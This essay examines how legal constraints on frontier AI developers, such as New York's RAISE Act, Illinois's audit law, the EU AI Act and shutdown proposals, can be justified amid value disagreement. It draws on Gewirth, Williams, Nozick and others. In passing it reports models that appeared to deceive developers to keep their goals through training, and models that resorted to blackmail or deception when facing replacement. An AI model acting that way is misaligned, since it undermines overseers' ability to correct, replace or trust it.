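# Justifying Constraints on Frontier AI Developers When People Disagree About Values

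## What is being justified, and what is in dispute?

Frontier AI regulation is law that targets the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence systems. In the United States, it has so far come mostly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a statute, and members of Congress have proposed measures that would go much further. Supporters say these laws help prevent disasters, while opponents say they restrict freedom and delay useful technology. The dispute over any particular bill also raises an older question in political philosophy about what could justify forcing someone to obey a rule when the people it affects do not share the values it serves.

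Defenders of a constraint have roughly four ways to justify it: they can derive it from a moral principle, argue that everyone it binds has reason to accept it, show that it is better than the available alternatives, or point to the fairness of the procedure that produced it. How well any of these works depends on what the constraint is and what the parties disagree about.

### Who the developers are

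A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are few of them, largely because of the expense. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten American firms build them.

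The definition of a frontier model can prejudge whether constraints on developers are justified. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. This suits a paper about managing those risks, but anyone who doubts the danger would have to deny that there are any frontier models to regulate. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines a frontier system by capability alone, as a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of its day. This definition is better for examining whether constraints are justified, because it leaves open whether such systems are dangerous.

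Legislators need a measurable way to decide which developers to regulate. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both cover anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Both place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan think computing power is a poor proxy for danger. Their best example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual computing threshold. They would rather base the law on features of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research. The revenue test partly does this, but it applies only to companies that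 also exceed the computing threshold.

### The constraints, from lightest to heaviest

Here, a constraint is a binding requirement on what a developer may build, test, release or keep secret. Constraints differ in how much say they leave the developer over whether to build or release a model.

Registration leaves a developer nearly all of its discretion. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current statement on file naming the company, its main owners and its contact people to operate a frontier model in New York. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the state has already opened registration, and the attorney general, Letitia James, announced an enforcement unit on November 17.

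The next constraints are duties to publish and report, which make up most of the RAISE Act. New York's governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the text from the New York State Senate, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk, which thresholds it uses, what precautions it takes, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators took part. It must report a critical safety incident to a state office within 72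 hours, and alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

None of these duties lets New York stop a release because officials think the model is too dangerous. The developer chooses the thresholds and precautions in its own framework, and it violates the law if it doesn't follow them. A company that publishes a lax framework and follows it may therefore face less legal risk than one that publishes a strict framework and sometimes falls short. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act contain similar duties.

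Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to mandate independent audits. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, while the public gets a summary and a redacted report. The auditor examines whether the company has substantially met the law's requirements and whether its internal controls are adequate, but nobody has to certify that the model is safe.

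An emergency power would reach further into the company's business, though only rarely. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal, sponsored by the California Democrat Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The company would still decide by itself what to release, which would change if the government could block models. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators want to let the federal government block unsafe models and to place a "duty of care" on AI firms (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm). Both remain proposals, although federal officials did hold back particular models in June 2026 under export-control law. Anderljung and colleagues had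 already raised a stronger measure in 2023, a licence that a developer would need before deploying a frontier model and perhaps before developing one.

The strictest constraint is prohibition. The 2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely.

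This ordering is rough. A shutdown order that takes effect overnight could hurt a company more than a month of testing would, and a ban on systems that nobody yet knows how to build might barely affect some developers.

### Three disputes that people run together

Two people who argue about whether New York should have passed its law may not be disagreeing about the same thing.

People may disagree about facts, such as how dangerous the systems are, how soon the danger will come, and whether a given rule would reduce it. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan described these questions as subject to "considerable uncertainty and disagreement." They gave the example of preliminary experiments in which sophisticated models appeared to deceive their developers to keep their original goals through further training. Researchers disputed whether the results were a reliable guide to behaviour outside the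 laboratory. More evidence can reduce such disagreements. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider producing this evidence arguably the main task of frontier regulation for now, which makes disclosure duties attractive even to people who are undecided about the risks.

Evidence does much less to resolve a disagreement about values, that is, about what matters and how much. Suppose everyone agreed that releasing a certain model a year early would save 10,000 lives through better medicine but carry a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths from the catastrophe is eight billion divided by a million, or 8,000. Someone who counts only expected deaths among the living would therefore release the model. Someone who also counts the generations that would never be born would probably refuse, because the possible loss is then many times larger. A person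 who believes that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without asking them might also refuse, regardless of these numbers.

Statutes settle such questions too, usually implicitly. The New York and Illinois laws define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident involving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. New York's law adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. This definition puts the death of 51 people in the same category as the death of everyone. It excludes a gradual loss of jobs, or of ordinary people's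 say in how their society runs, however large the loss. There may be good practical reasons for defining catastrophic risk this way, but no measurement of an AI system could show a legislature that its definition was the right one.

Many claims in this debate are partly factual and partly evaluative. Schuett and colleagues base their advice to regulators on seven stated assumptions. Most of these are factual, such as that regulators have limited expertise and that many safety practices are still immature. Another assumption, that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest, is partly evaluative. Investigators can find out what a company's incentives are, but someone still has to say what the public interest consists of, and the parties may disagree again about that.

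Philosophers call a disagreement reasonable when it persists among informed people who argue in good faith. Disagreements about values are often reasonable in this sense. Not every dispute over AI law is, because a great deal of money depends on the outcome and some people argue for financial gain.

The remaining dispute is over whether any values are objectively correct. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Anti-realists deny this, and some treat moral claims as expressions of attitude or products of convention. This dispute is separate from the question of which values a person holds. Two realists can disagree completely about a ban on superintelligence, each convinced that the other is mistaken, while two anti-realists campaign for it together.

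Confusing the status of values with their content leads to bad arguments both for and against constraining developers. The subjectivity of values would not show that the state is wrong to impose them on developers. "The state should not impose values" is itself a moral claim, so if subjectivity undermines moral claims, it undermines this one too. Leaving developers alone also involves a value judgment, because people who never agreed to the risk then have to live with it. Nor does the existence of correct values by itself give anyone a right to enforce them, since a person can be right about what matters and still have no authority over others.

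### Two kinds of justification and four questions

A foundational justification derives a constraint from a moral principle that its defenders consider correct or binding on everyone. For example, one might argue that nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their consent, that releasing an untested frontier model does exactly that, and that the law may therefore require testing first. If this argument succeeds, it justifies the requirement no matter how many people dislike it. But a critic who rejects the principle, or who accepts it with an exception for small risks, has no reason to accept the rest of the argument.

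A comparative justification shows that a constraint is better than the available alternatives, without establishing what would be ideal. New York's legislators made this kind of argument in the findings that open their amended law. They observed that the major developers had already made it an industry practice to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave information consistent and sufficient enough to protect the public. They concluded that mandatory, standardised disclosure was necessary. The baseline for comparison is voluntary publication. To make their case, the legislators needed a fair description of that baseline and a standard by which more consistent information counts as an improvement, but not a theory of perfect AI policy. An opponent could accept the description and still object that the comparison left out a better option, or that the gain was not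 worth the compliance costs.

Either kind of argument can prove less than its author hopes, so it helps to ask whether each one shows that some constraint is permissible, which constraint that is, how strict it may be, and who may impose it.

The principle that people have a right to know about serious dangers to which others expose them gives decent support to some duty of disclosure, or at least to the view that a legislature may impose one. That a legislature must impose one is a further claim. The principle does not settle whether publication is enough or whether the public also needs auditors. It offers little guidance on how strict the duty should be, and no reason to choose a threshold of 50 deaths over 500 or a deadline of 72 hours over a week.

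The form of a rule can also make its strictness harder to judge. Schuett and colleagues distinguish broad principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") from specific rules, such as a requirement to evaluate models by a set protocol, and they recommend starting mostly with principles under close oversight. A principle that broad may be very demanding or hardly demanding at all, depending on the official who interprets it.

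That is one reason to keep the last of the four questions separate from the others. Legitimacy is a body's right to make binding decisions, whether or not those decisions are correct. Someone could approve of every duty in the RAISE Act and still think that the federal government, rather than a state, should impose such duties. This dispute is ongoing. The Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws, and Illinois has barred its municipalities from regulating frontier models.

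### An invented example

The arguments are easier to compare in a made-up case where a legislature has four options. N makes no special rule for frontier developers, who remain subject to ordinary law. R requires them to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as New York does. T, which is close to the Senate proposal, requires testing before release and lets a public body block a model. P bans the development of superintelligence until its developers have shown it to be safe. Four outlooks rank the options as follows.

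| Outlook | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | R | N | T | P |
| Welfare of people now alive | T | R | N | P |
| Future generations | P | T | R | N |
| Human dignity | T | P | R | N |

Someone who puts liberty first might welcome R, since people who know about a risk can make their own choices about it, but would prefer no rule to making developers ask permission, and would like a ban least. Someone concerned with the welfare of people now alive might think testing worth a short delay, because a disaster would kill the very people who stand to benefit from AI, but consider a ban the worst option, because many of those people would die waiting for the medicine. This is a form of person-affecting view, on which what matters is how people who exist now fare, not whether more people come to exist. For someone who thinks mainly of future generations, the stricter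 the rule the better, because extinction would prevent all future lives, and a delay of some decades would matter very little by comparison. A defender of human dignity might prefer T, because they want accountable people to decide on each powerful system before it enters other people's lives, and might prefer a ban to R or N, because a ban keeps human beings in charge while R and N leave the decision with the companies.

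The rankings depend on factual beliefs that all four parties share. They believe that the risk is real, that tests catch some dangerous models, and that the legislature could enforce a ban. If those beliefs change, the order may change even if the parties' values do not. A person devoted to future generations who expected a ban only to shift the work to less careful developers abroad could well move P from first place to last. People who share an outlook also differ in how they rank the options. Many who care most about liberty would put N above R, and some religious defenders of human dignity would rank the ban first. Most people are drawn to more than one of these outlooks and have never ranked the options.

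## Does any moral principle bind people whatever else they value?

The four parties in the invented legislature rank the options differently, and none has an obvious claim to overrule the others. A foundational justification would need a principle that binds all four, including those who dislike it. The depth of their disagreement may suggest that no such principle exists, but it does not prove this.

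### What disagreement shows

In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) quote the philosopher Folke Tersman on how widespread moral disagreement is, then defend a principle that they think binds any rational agent, human or artificial. These positions are consistent because people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer, as geologists once did about whether the continents move.

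Moral disagreement implies that there are no moral truths only if we add a further premise, perhaps that informed people arguing in good faith would have converged on the truth by now if there were one. This premise has some force, and persistent disagreement probably should lower people's confidence in their own moral views. But informed people have also failed to converge on whether moral truths exist, so the same premise would imply that there is no truth about that either.

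A correct moral view would not end the dispute, because the people who held it would look to everyone else just like people who were confidently mistaken. A legislature has no way to tell the two groups apart.

If no moral claim is true, the moral objections to constraining AI developers fail along with the moral case for it. The English philosopher Bernard Williams remarks in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that when a system of rules is silent on some matter, people can take the silence as permission, but that where there is no law at all, silence is "simply silence". Likewise, without moral truths, developers would have no moral duty to test a model before release and no moral right to release one untested.

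If sceptics are right that no moral principle binds people whatever else they value, then neither does the presumption of liberty, which requires anyone who wants to coerce others to first give a good reason. Opponents of a ban can still argue that it would fail by legislators' own standards, for instance because the work would move abroad. Supporters can also appeal to legislators' standards, so scepticism favours neither side.

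A review of Williams's book in The New York Review of Books distinguishes two ways morality could be objective. Moral claims could be true of the world, much as scientific claims are, or anyone who reasons about what to do could thereby be committed to certain moral claims. An argument of the second kind would be especially useful in politics because it would start from things opponents already accept, so they would not have to perceive a moral fact that they say they cannot see.

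### From having a purpose to having a right

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth made the most ambitious argument of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He concluded that every agent must respect the rights of all agents to freedom and well-being, a principle he called the Principle of Generic Consistency. Capps and Pattinson, in *The Past, Present and Future of Ethical Rationalism*, classify the argument as "strong" ethical rationalism because it addresses both the relativist, who denies that reason can determine what is right, and the amoralist, who denies having any moral obligations. Gewirth uses only premises that nobody who acts for a purpose could coherently deny, whereas a weaker argument could start from something its audience happens to believe.

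Suppose an executive at a frontier developer regards morality as superstition and wants to release a new model tomorrow. By acting on this purpose, she shows that she values it, even if she does not think it morally good. Whatever her purpose, she also needs to be alive, in tolerable health and free from coercion. Gewirth calls these the generic conditions of agency and groups them under freedom and well-being. Anyone who wants an end ought to secure the means it requires or give up the end. So the executive ought to defend her own freedom and well-being, unless she is willing to accept damage to her ability to act.

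So far the argument concerns only her, but other people can take away her life and liberty. Gewirth infers that she must claim a right to them, that is, she must think others ought not to interfere with them against her will and ought to help her when she cannot secure them by her own efforts.

She might claim the right only for herself, because she is an exceptionally gifted founder. But then she would lack the right if she were less gifted, and the earlier steps did not depend on her gifts. She had to claim the right simply because she acts for purposes, and a less gifted person does that too. She therefore has to accept that acting for purposes is enough to give anyone the right, including the people who would die if her model helped someone build a weapon.

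The argument is long enough to hide a mistake, and computer scientists have looked for one. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) encoded the argument in a formal logic and checked it with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each inference. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), the work exposed some minor issues, which the researchers fixed. This is good evidence that the conclusion follows from the premises as encoded, but it cannot show that a real executive has to accept those premises, or that the encoding captures what she is committed to when she acts.

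### Does needing something give anyone a right to it?

Williams accepts this argument's assumptions about what agents need, and he considers its last step, from one agent's right to everyone's, "certainly sound". He thinks the argument goes wrong earlier, when the agent first claims a right.

Suppose two companies are bidding for the same scarce computer chips. Each wants the other to withdraw and can see that its rival is rational to want the same, but this gives neither a reason to drop its bid. Williams thinks freedom works the same way. The executive can agree that a member of the public is as rational in demanding his freedom as she is in demanding hers, but his demand may still give her no reason to respect his freedom.

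A follower of Gewirth might reply that if the executive does not forbid other people to interfere with her, she must be permitting them to. "But why must I prescribe any rule?" Williams asks. The executive may want her freedom and fight for it without wanting to permit or forbid anything, or having any opinion about what anyone has a right to do. Williams also does not see why, if wanting something were enough to justify laying down a rule, she should stop at freedom. She could prescribe that nobody interfere with any of her projects.

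These objections rest on a difference between working out what is true and working out what to do. When the executive asks whether her model could help someone make a virus, the evidence that settles the question for her should settle it for anyone else who asks, including her critics. When she asks what to do, she is asking about her own action, which will come from her own desires. According to Williams, rational reflection alone does not oblige her to seek a conclusion in harmony with everyone else's.

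In *Williams' False Dilemma*, the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld (2013) concedes that this defeats the argument Williams describes but denies that Gewirth made that argument. On his reading, Gewirth's argument begins with what it is to act rather than with what the executive wants, so it applies even if she does not want to go on living. If she acts for a purpose but denies that she ought either to secure the means to it or to give it up, she fails to understand what it is to act. She cannot claim a right to all her projects just because she wants them to succeed, since being an agent did not require her to choose them.

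As for staying silent, Beyleveld lists four views the agent could take of interference against her will: that it is required, permitted, forbidden, or neither permitted nor forbidden. Williams recommends the last. Beyleveld replies that this view would leave the agent free not to oppose the interference, whereas the earlier steps showed that she must oppose it for as long as she acts. Only the view that interference is forbidden is consistent with that.

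This argument is ingenious, but it seems to confuse opposing something with thinking it wrong. A chess player who is trying to win must oppose attacks on her king, or she has misunderstood the game, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty not to attack. Beyleveld could answer that chess is optional, while nobody can act without being an agent. That would make the executive's opposition inescapable, but it is hard to see how it would turn that opposition into a complaint that someone had wronged her.

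Beyleveld also argues that the executive and the member of the public have the same reason to defend themselves, which is that each is an agent, so she cannot treat his reason as merely similar to hers. But the same reason can support different actions for different people. Every parent has a reason to look after their child because the child is their own, and it doesn't follow that every parent must look after every child equally.

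Beyleveld offers another argument in a later retrospective, *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*. If the executive agreed to be impartial, and so gave other agents' basic commitments the same authority over her actions as her own, she would have to grant them rights. Beyleveld thinks this could happen only if her commitment to defending herself already amounted to claiming a right, but impartiality may have supplied what that commitment lacked.

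Beyleveld also answers the philosopher David Enoch, a critic who would ask why anyone should care about the commitments that come with being an agent. He replies that a person who asks this is already considering what she has reason to do, and cannot coherently do so while implying that she is not an agent. This reply has less force against someone who never asks the question.

Philosophers still disagree, but Williams appears to have the stronger argument, and a legislature would be unwise to base a statute on the claim that amoralists contradict themselves. It could instead rely on Beyleveld's fallback argument that anyone who already believes all agents deserve equal concern and respect must accept Gewirth's principle, because one cannot sincerely respect people while denying them what they need in order to act. Capps and Pattinson point out that all human rights instruments make or imply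 this assumption of equal concern and respect. Few participants in the debate over AI law are amoralists, and OpenAI, whose stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, could hardly reject the assumption. Under the fallback argument, the principle no longer binds people whatever else they value, but it still binds the very many people who value equal respect.

### Protecting what every other value depends on

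Roger Brownsword, a law professor who has written several books with Beyleveld, gives regulators an argument that relies less on the disputed step. In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019), he complains that regulators weigh rights, interests and policies against one another without a clear order of priority. He proposes that they first protect "the commons", meaning the conditions that any human community needs, then respect the fundamental values of their own community, and then find an acceptable balance among legitimate interests. Each responsibility always outranks those after it. The second and third vary between societies, but he calls the first "cosmopolitan and non-negotiable".

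The commons includes whatever people need to stay alive, such as food, water, medical treatment and protection from assault. It also includes what they need to run their own lives, such as enough trust and predictability to make plans, and what they need to form moral views and act on them. Brownsword reasons that without these things nobody can pursue any plan, selfish or noble, or even argue about which plans are good. A libertarian and a religious conservative both rely on them, so both have a reason to want regulators to protect the commons first.

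In his hierarchy, a model that helps with a biological weapon or escapes control threatens the commons, while the cost of compliance is one of the interests to be balanced at the bottom. It therefore makes sense that New York law does not count a fall in share values as property damage. But it seems odd that the law treats $1 billion of property damage as equivalent to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, unless the property is something people's lives depend on, such as a power grid.

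But protecting the commons does not have to win every trade-off just because everything depends on it. Everything a driver values depends on her staying alive, yet nobody thinks she is irrational to accept a tiny risk of death by driving to a concert. Brownsword's ranking is compelling when one option would destroy the commons and another would preserve it, but much less so when the options differ by a small probability of destruction, as AI policy options often do.

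The ranking also helps little when the commons is at stake on both sides. The welfare-minded party in the invented legislature opposes P because people would die waiting for medicine that advanced AI might have produced. Brownsword lists available medical treatment among the conditions of existence, and one could argue over whether a cure nobody has found yet counts. He acknowledges that working out what the commons contains will not be mechanical and may cause controversy.

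### Machines that behave like agents

If Gewirth's principle binds every agent that reasons, it might bind AI systems as well as their makers, as Kornai and colleagues hope. They worry that a system's alignment with human values may fade as the system develops, but they expect its rationality only to increase, so they would rather base its ethics on its reasoning.

A legislature should be slow to accept this as a substitute for constraints on developers. If Williams is right, a system could reason flawlessly about what it needs to keep running, recognise that humans have needs too, and infer nothing about how to treat them. Even if he is wrong, a system that could prove the principle might not act on it. Kornai and colleagues see this difficulty and discuss whether the part of a system that makes deductions should be able to override the part that pursues its goals. They describe much of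 their programme as a research plan.

Nobody can be certain that another person is an agent. Beyleveld, a follower of Gewirth, argues that one should still treat whatever behaves like an agent as an agent, because treating a real agent as a mere thing violates its rights, while the opposite mistake violates nobody's.

Some AI systems now behave much like agents. When Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, some resorted to blackmail or deception when they faced replacement. On Beyleveld's reasoning, this behavior gives people some reason to treat such systems provisionally as agents, without first deciding whether they are conscious.

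When duties to humans and to AI systems conflict, this reasoning mostly favours humans. Capps and Pattinson describe a further rule that when duties to two beings that may or may not be agents conflict, one should avoid the more probable harm. Humans are much more likely to be agents than any language model is. If keeping a model running endangered people's lives, people could therefore shut it down or confine it, unless a milder measure would protect them equally well. Developers would need to build their systems so that people could still do this, and a legislature could require them to. The reasoning lends some support to an emergency shutdown power like the one Congress is considering.

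This sort of precaution deals with doubt about who or what is an agent. In debates about catastrophe, precaution usually means guarding against a harm that may not occur, and the rule for uncertain agents is little help with that.

### How much risk is too much?

If the legislature adopts Gewirth's principle, even if only through the fallback, it has a fairly good reason to prefer R to N. The principle includes a right to help. According to Capps and Pattinson, people can claim this help only with what they cannot secure by their own efforts, and only from someone who can give it without a comparable loss. Members of the public cannot inspect an unreleased model for themselves, and a company that has to publish a safety plan loses nothing comparable to a life.

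T does nearly as well, given the parties' shared belief that tests catch some dangerous models. Gewirth ranks what people need to act at all, such as life, above what they need to maintain their present level of success, and both above what would increase that level. A few weeks of extra revenue for a developer usually falls into the lowest category.

But this is a ranking of goods, and regulators mostly deal with risks to those goods. A right against every risk would be absurd. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast, which exposes a neighbour to perhaps a one-in-billions chance of dying in a fire. An obvious remedy is to limit the right to risks above some threshold.

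It is hard to find a threshold that works for AI. In the earlier example, a release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, so each person's risk of death is one in a million. If the threshold is one in 100,000, the release violates nobody's right, even though it could kill the whole species at once. If the threshold is one in ten million, the release violates everyone's right, but a good deal of ordinary driving and construction probably violates people's rights too. One could set a lower threshold just for disasters that would kill many people at once, but that requires a view about how numbers matter, and Gewirth's derivation contains nothing about probabilities or numbers of victims.

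Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, takes his theory of rights largely from Kant and Gewirth. Some risks are so much a part of everyday action that a general prohibition would severely restrict people's freedom. Others would leave people's well-being poorly protected if everyone were generally permitted to impose them, and for these he requires "sufficient reasons". Releasing a model that might kill millions surely belongs in the second group. Requiring sufficient reasons improves on a bare threshold because the benefits of the release and the possibility of safer alternatives can count as well as the size of the risk. But it also revives the original dispute, since the welfare-minded party may consider a likely cure for cancer a sufficient reason while the party devoted to future generations may not.

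Gewirth's principle may not support that last party's main reason for ranking P first, which was that future people would never come to exist. The principle gives rights to agents, so killing everyone alive would violate the rights of billions. It is much less clear that it would also violate the rights of people who never came to exist as a result.

A constraint can also damage the agency it is meant to protect, but P would not do so merely by stopping a company from building superintelligence. Beyleveld's reply to Williams implies that agents have no general right to their particular projects, and Williams doubts that corporations are the kind of agents ethics is about. A developer's employees would keep their lives, their health and nearly all of their freedom.

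Enforcement is a more serious concern. To be sure that nobody was building superintelligence in secret, a government might have to monitor computing facilities, researchers' communications and perhaps their unpublished work. Brownsword considers freedom from intrusive surveillance part of the commons. He also warns against rules that do too much, borrowing a thought experiment from the philosopher Shannon Vallor in which the laws of ancient Athens guide people so smoothly that they almost never do wrong and cannot explain why what they do is good. Neither Vallor nor Brownsword thinks such people would be moral agents. Banning one technology is very far from that, but having a government screen every line of research for danger would be somewhat closer.

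Gewirth's ranking does not resolve this conflict, because life and freedom from coercion both belong to its highest category. A similar conflict arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the state restricted some people's freedom to protect others. In *The Concept of Human Rights in the UDHR*, Beyleveld and Pattinson apply Gewirth's principle to the claims of people who refused masks and vaccinations. An official who accepts the principle still has to judge how much danger a measure removes and how much freedom it takes away.

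Who makes that judgment matters, because Beyleveld holds that a rule inconsistent with the principle creates no valid obligation, no matter who enacted it. A developer applying Gewirth's principle in good faith could put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion and conclude that P needlessly restricts its researchers and does not bind them. A neighbour also applying it in good faith could put the chance at one in ten and conclude that the state wrongs everyone as long as it leaves N in place.

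## What if both the public and the developers appeal to rights?

A legislature can usually find rights in a constitution or charter, so it does not have to derive them from the nature of agency, as Gewirth tried to do. These rights are law, so they bind even people who reject the philosophy behind them. But developers can cite them as easily as worried members of the public can, and have begun to do so in court.

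### Rights and the market in the EU's AI Act

The first article of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lists the law's purposes as improving the EU's single market for goods and services, encouraging trustworthy AI, supporting innovation, and protecting health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The market comes first in this list for a legal reason. The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Charter expressly creates no new powers. The Act therefore rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules that help the single market work. The EU's Court of Justice enforced this limit in 2000, when it annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because parts of it did nothing to help trade, whatever their benefits for public health. A member of the European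 Parliament who believed that AI threatened people's lives would still have had to argue that differing national AI laws would obstruct the market.

Hasib and Eko (2026) argue in *Between Duty and Discipline* that this legal basis subordinates rights to market standardisation. That seems too strong, because Article 114 gives the EU the power to act instead of leaving the matter to member states, but is weak evidence of why legislators wanted to act. Hasib and Eko also worked from the 2021 proposal, which had no duties for general-purpose models. The final Act refers to both the market and rights in defining "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

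The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also document the model and inform the companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. Much heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in New York and Illinois, and the European Commission can designate others. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, partly by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft. From August 2026 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a company restrict,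 withdraw or recall a model.

This falls between R and T on the invented legislature's scale. Developers can release a model without official approval, but officials can have it removed afterwards.

The Charter does not obviously favour these duties over lighter or heavier ones. It protects life, privacy and personal data, but also property, expression, scientific research and the freedom to conduct a business. A law may limit any of these rights if it leaves the essence of the right intact and the limit is necessary and proportionate. OpenAI and an EU citizen worried about AI could therefore both cite the Charter, and a court would have to decide what was proportionate.

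European human rights law, unlike the earlier arguments, gives a reason to think that a government sometimes *must* constrain a dangerous activity. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned of the danger. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, held in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) that the state had violated the right to life by failing to take the necessary preventive measures. If officials had a comparably specific warning about a frontier model, did nothing, and people died, the victims' families could make a similar argument. General worry about AI would probably not be enough, because the officials in Istanbul knew which tip was dangerous and why.

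### Risk without consent

The moral version of the rights case starts from each person's right not to be killed by others, which they have whether or not any charter recognizes it. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a stranger wrongs the stranger even if the chamber is empty, so the right seems to cover serious risks of death too. If releasing a frontier model exposes people to such a risk, and almost none of them have agreed to it, the developer wrongs the rest and the law may intervene.

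But a right against every risk would forbid much of ordinary life, including driving, which is the same problem Gewirth's principle faces. The American libertarian Robert Nozick, who gave rights as much weight as any modern philosopher, raised it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked how likely a violation of someone's right must be before imposing that risk itself violates the right, and he could not see how the natural-rights tradition could draw the line in a principled way.

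Nozick considered letting people take risks as long as they compensate either those they harm or everyone they expose. Compensating only the victims works tolerably well for a dented car, but badly for death, and worse for a catastrophe that kills the victims, their heirs and the company's shareholders together. Paying everyone in advance is at least possible. If a model exposed everyone to a one-in-a-million risk of death, and each person would accept $10 for that risk, the developer would owe the world's eight billion people $80 billion before releasing it.

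But some people would not accept $10, or any sum. Nozick also gave a reason to doubt that even full compensation makes up for a lack of consent. Full compensation leaves the exposed person exactly as well off as before, so whoever imposes the risk keeps the whole gain. If the developer had needed permission, people could have held out for a share of it.

Nozick also thought that the public sometimes owes compensation to people whose risky activities it forbids. If it forbids a person with epilepsy to drive, it should make up for the disadvantage, because driving is an ordinary activity that most people are free to do and that matters a good deal to their lives. He framed this principle so that nobody has to compensate a person who is forbidden to play Russian roulette on others. Only a few firms train frontier models, so training one is hardly an ordinary activity. On Nozick's account, then,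 a legislature that banned it as too dangerous would probably owe the developers nothing.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a different answer, based on fair exchange. He suggests that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable when it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This explains why driving is usually permissible. The pedestrian a driver endangers today may drive tomorrow. Even if she never does, ambulances and delivery vans will use the same road for her benefit.

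Frontier AI does not fit this pattern so well. A dangerous model would pose a far greater risk to a farmer in Chad than the farmer poses to a software engineer in San Francisco. The exchange could still be fair if the farmer received benefits such as a new malaria drug. The objection is therefore partly about distribution. A legislature could answer it by making developers share their gains more widely, though this would leave the risk unchanged. None of N, R, T or P would require such sharing.

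### Whose complaint counts, and when

Contractualists test a rule by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it. T. M. Scanlon's version, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), compares the strongest objection any one person has to permitting an act with the strongest objection any one person has to forbidding it. A million small complaints therefore cannot add up to outweigh one person's very serious complaint. When an act is risky, the verdict depends heavily on whether people state their complaints before or after they learn the outcome.

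Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) illustrates this with a choice between two vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless the government acts. One vaccine will certainly save every child, but each will lose the use of a leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about a thousand children will die. Before the outcome is known, the riskier vaccine is arguably the better prospect for every child, and none has a reason to object. Afterwards, about a thousand children have died so that the others could keep the use of both legs, and each child who died has a stronger complaint than anyone would have had under the safer vaccine. Frick defends judging the choice by each child's prospects beforehand. In his book, Scanlon instead considers the burdens people eventually bear and does not discount them for being unlikely.

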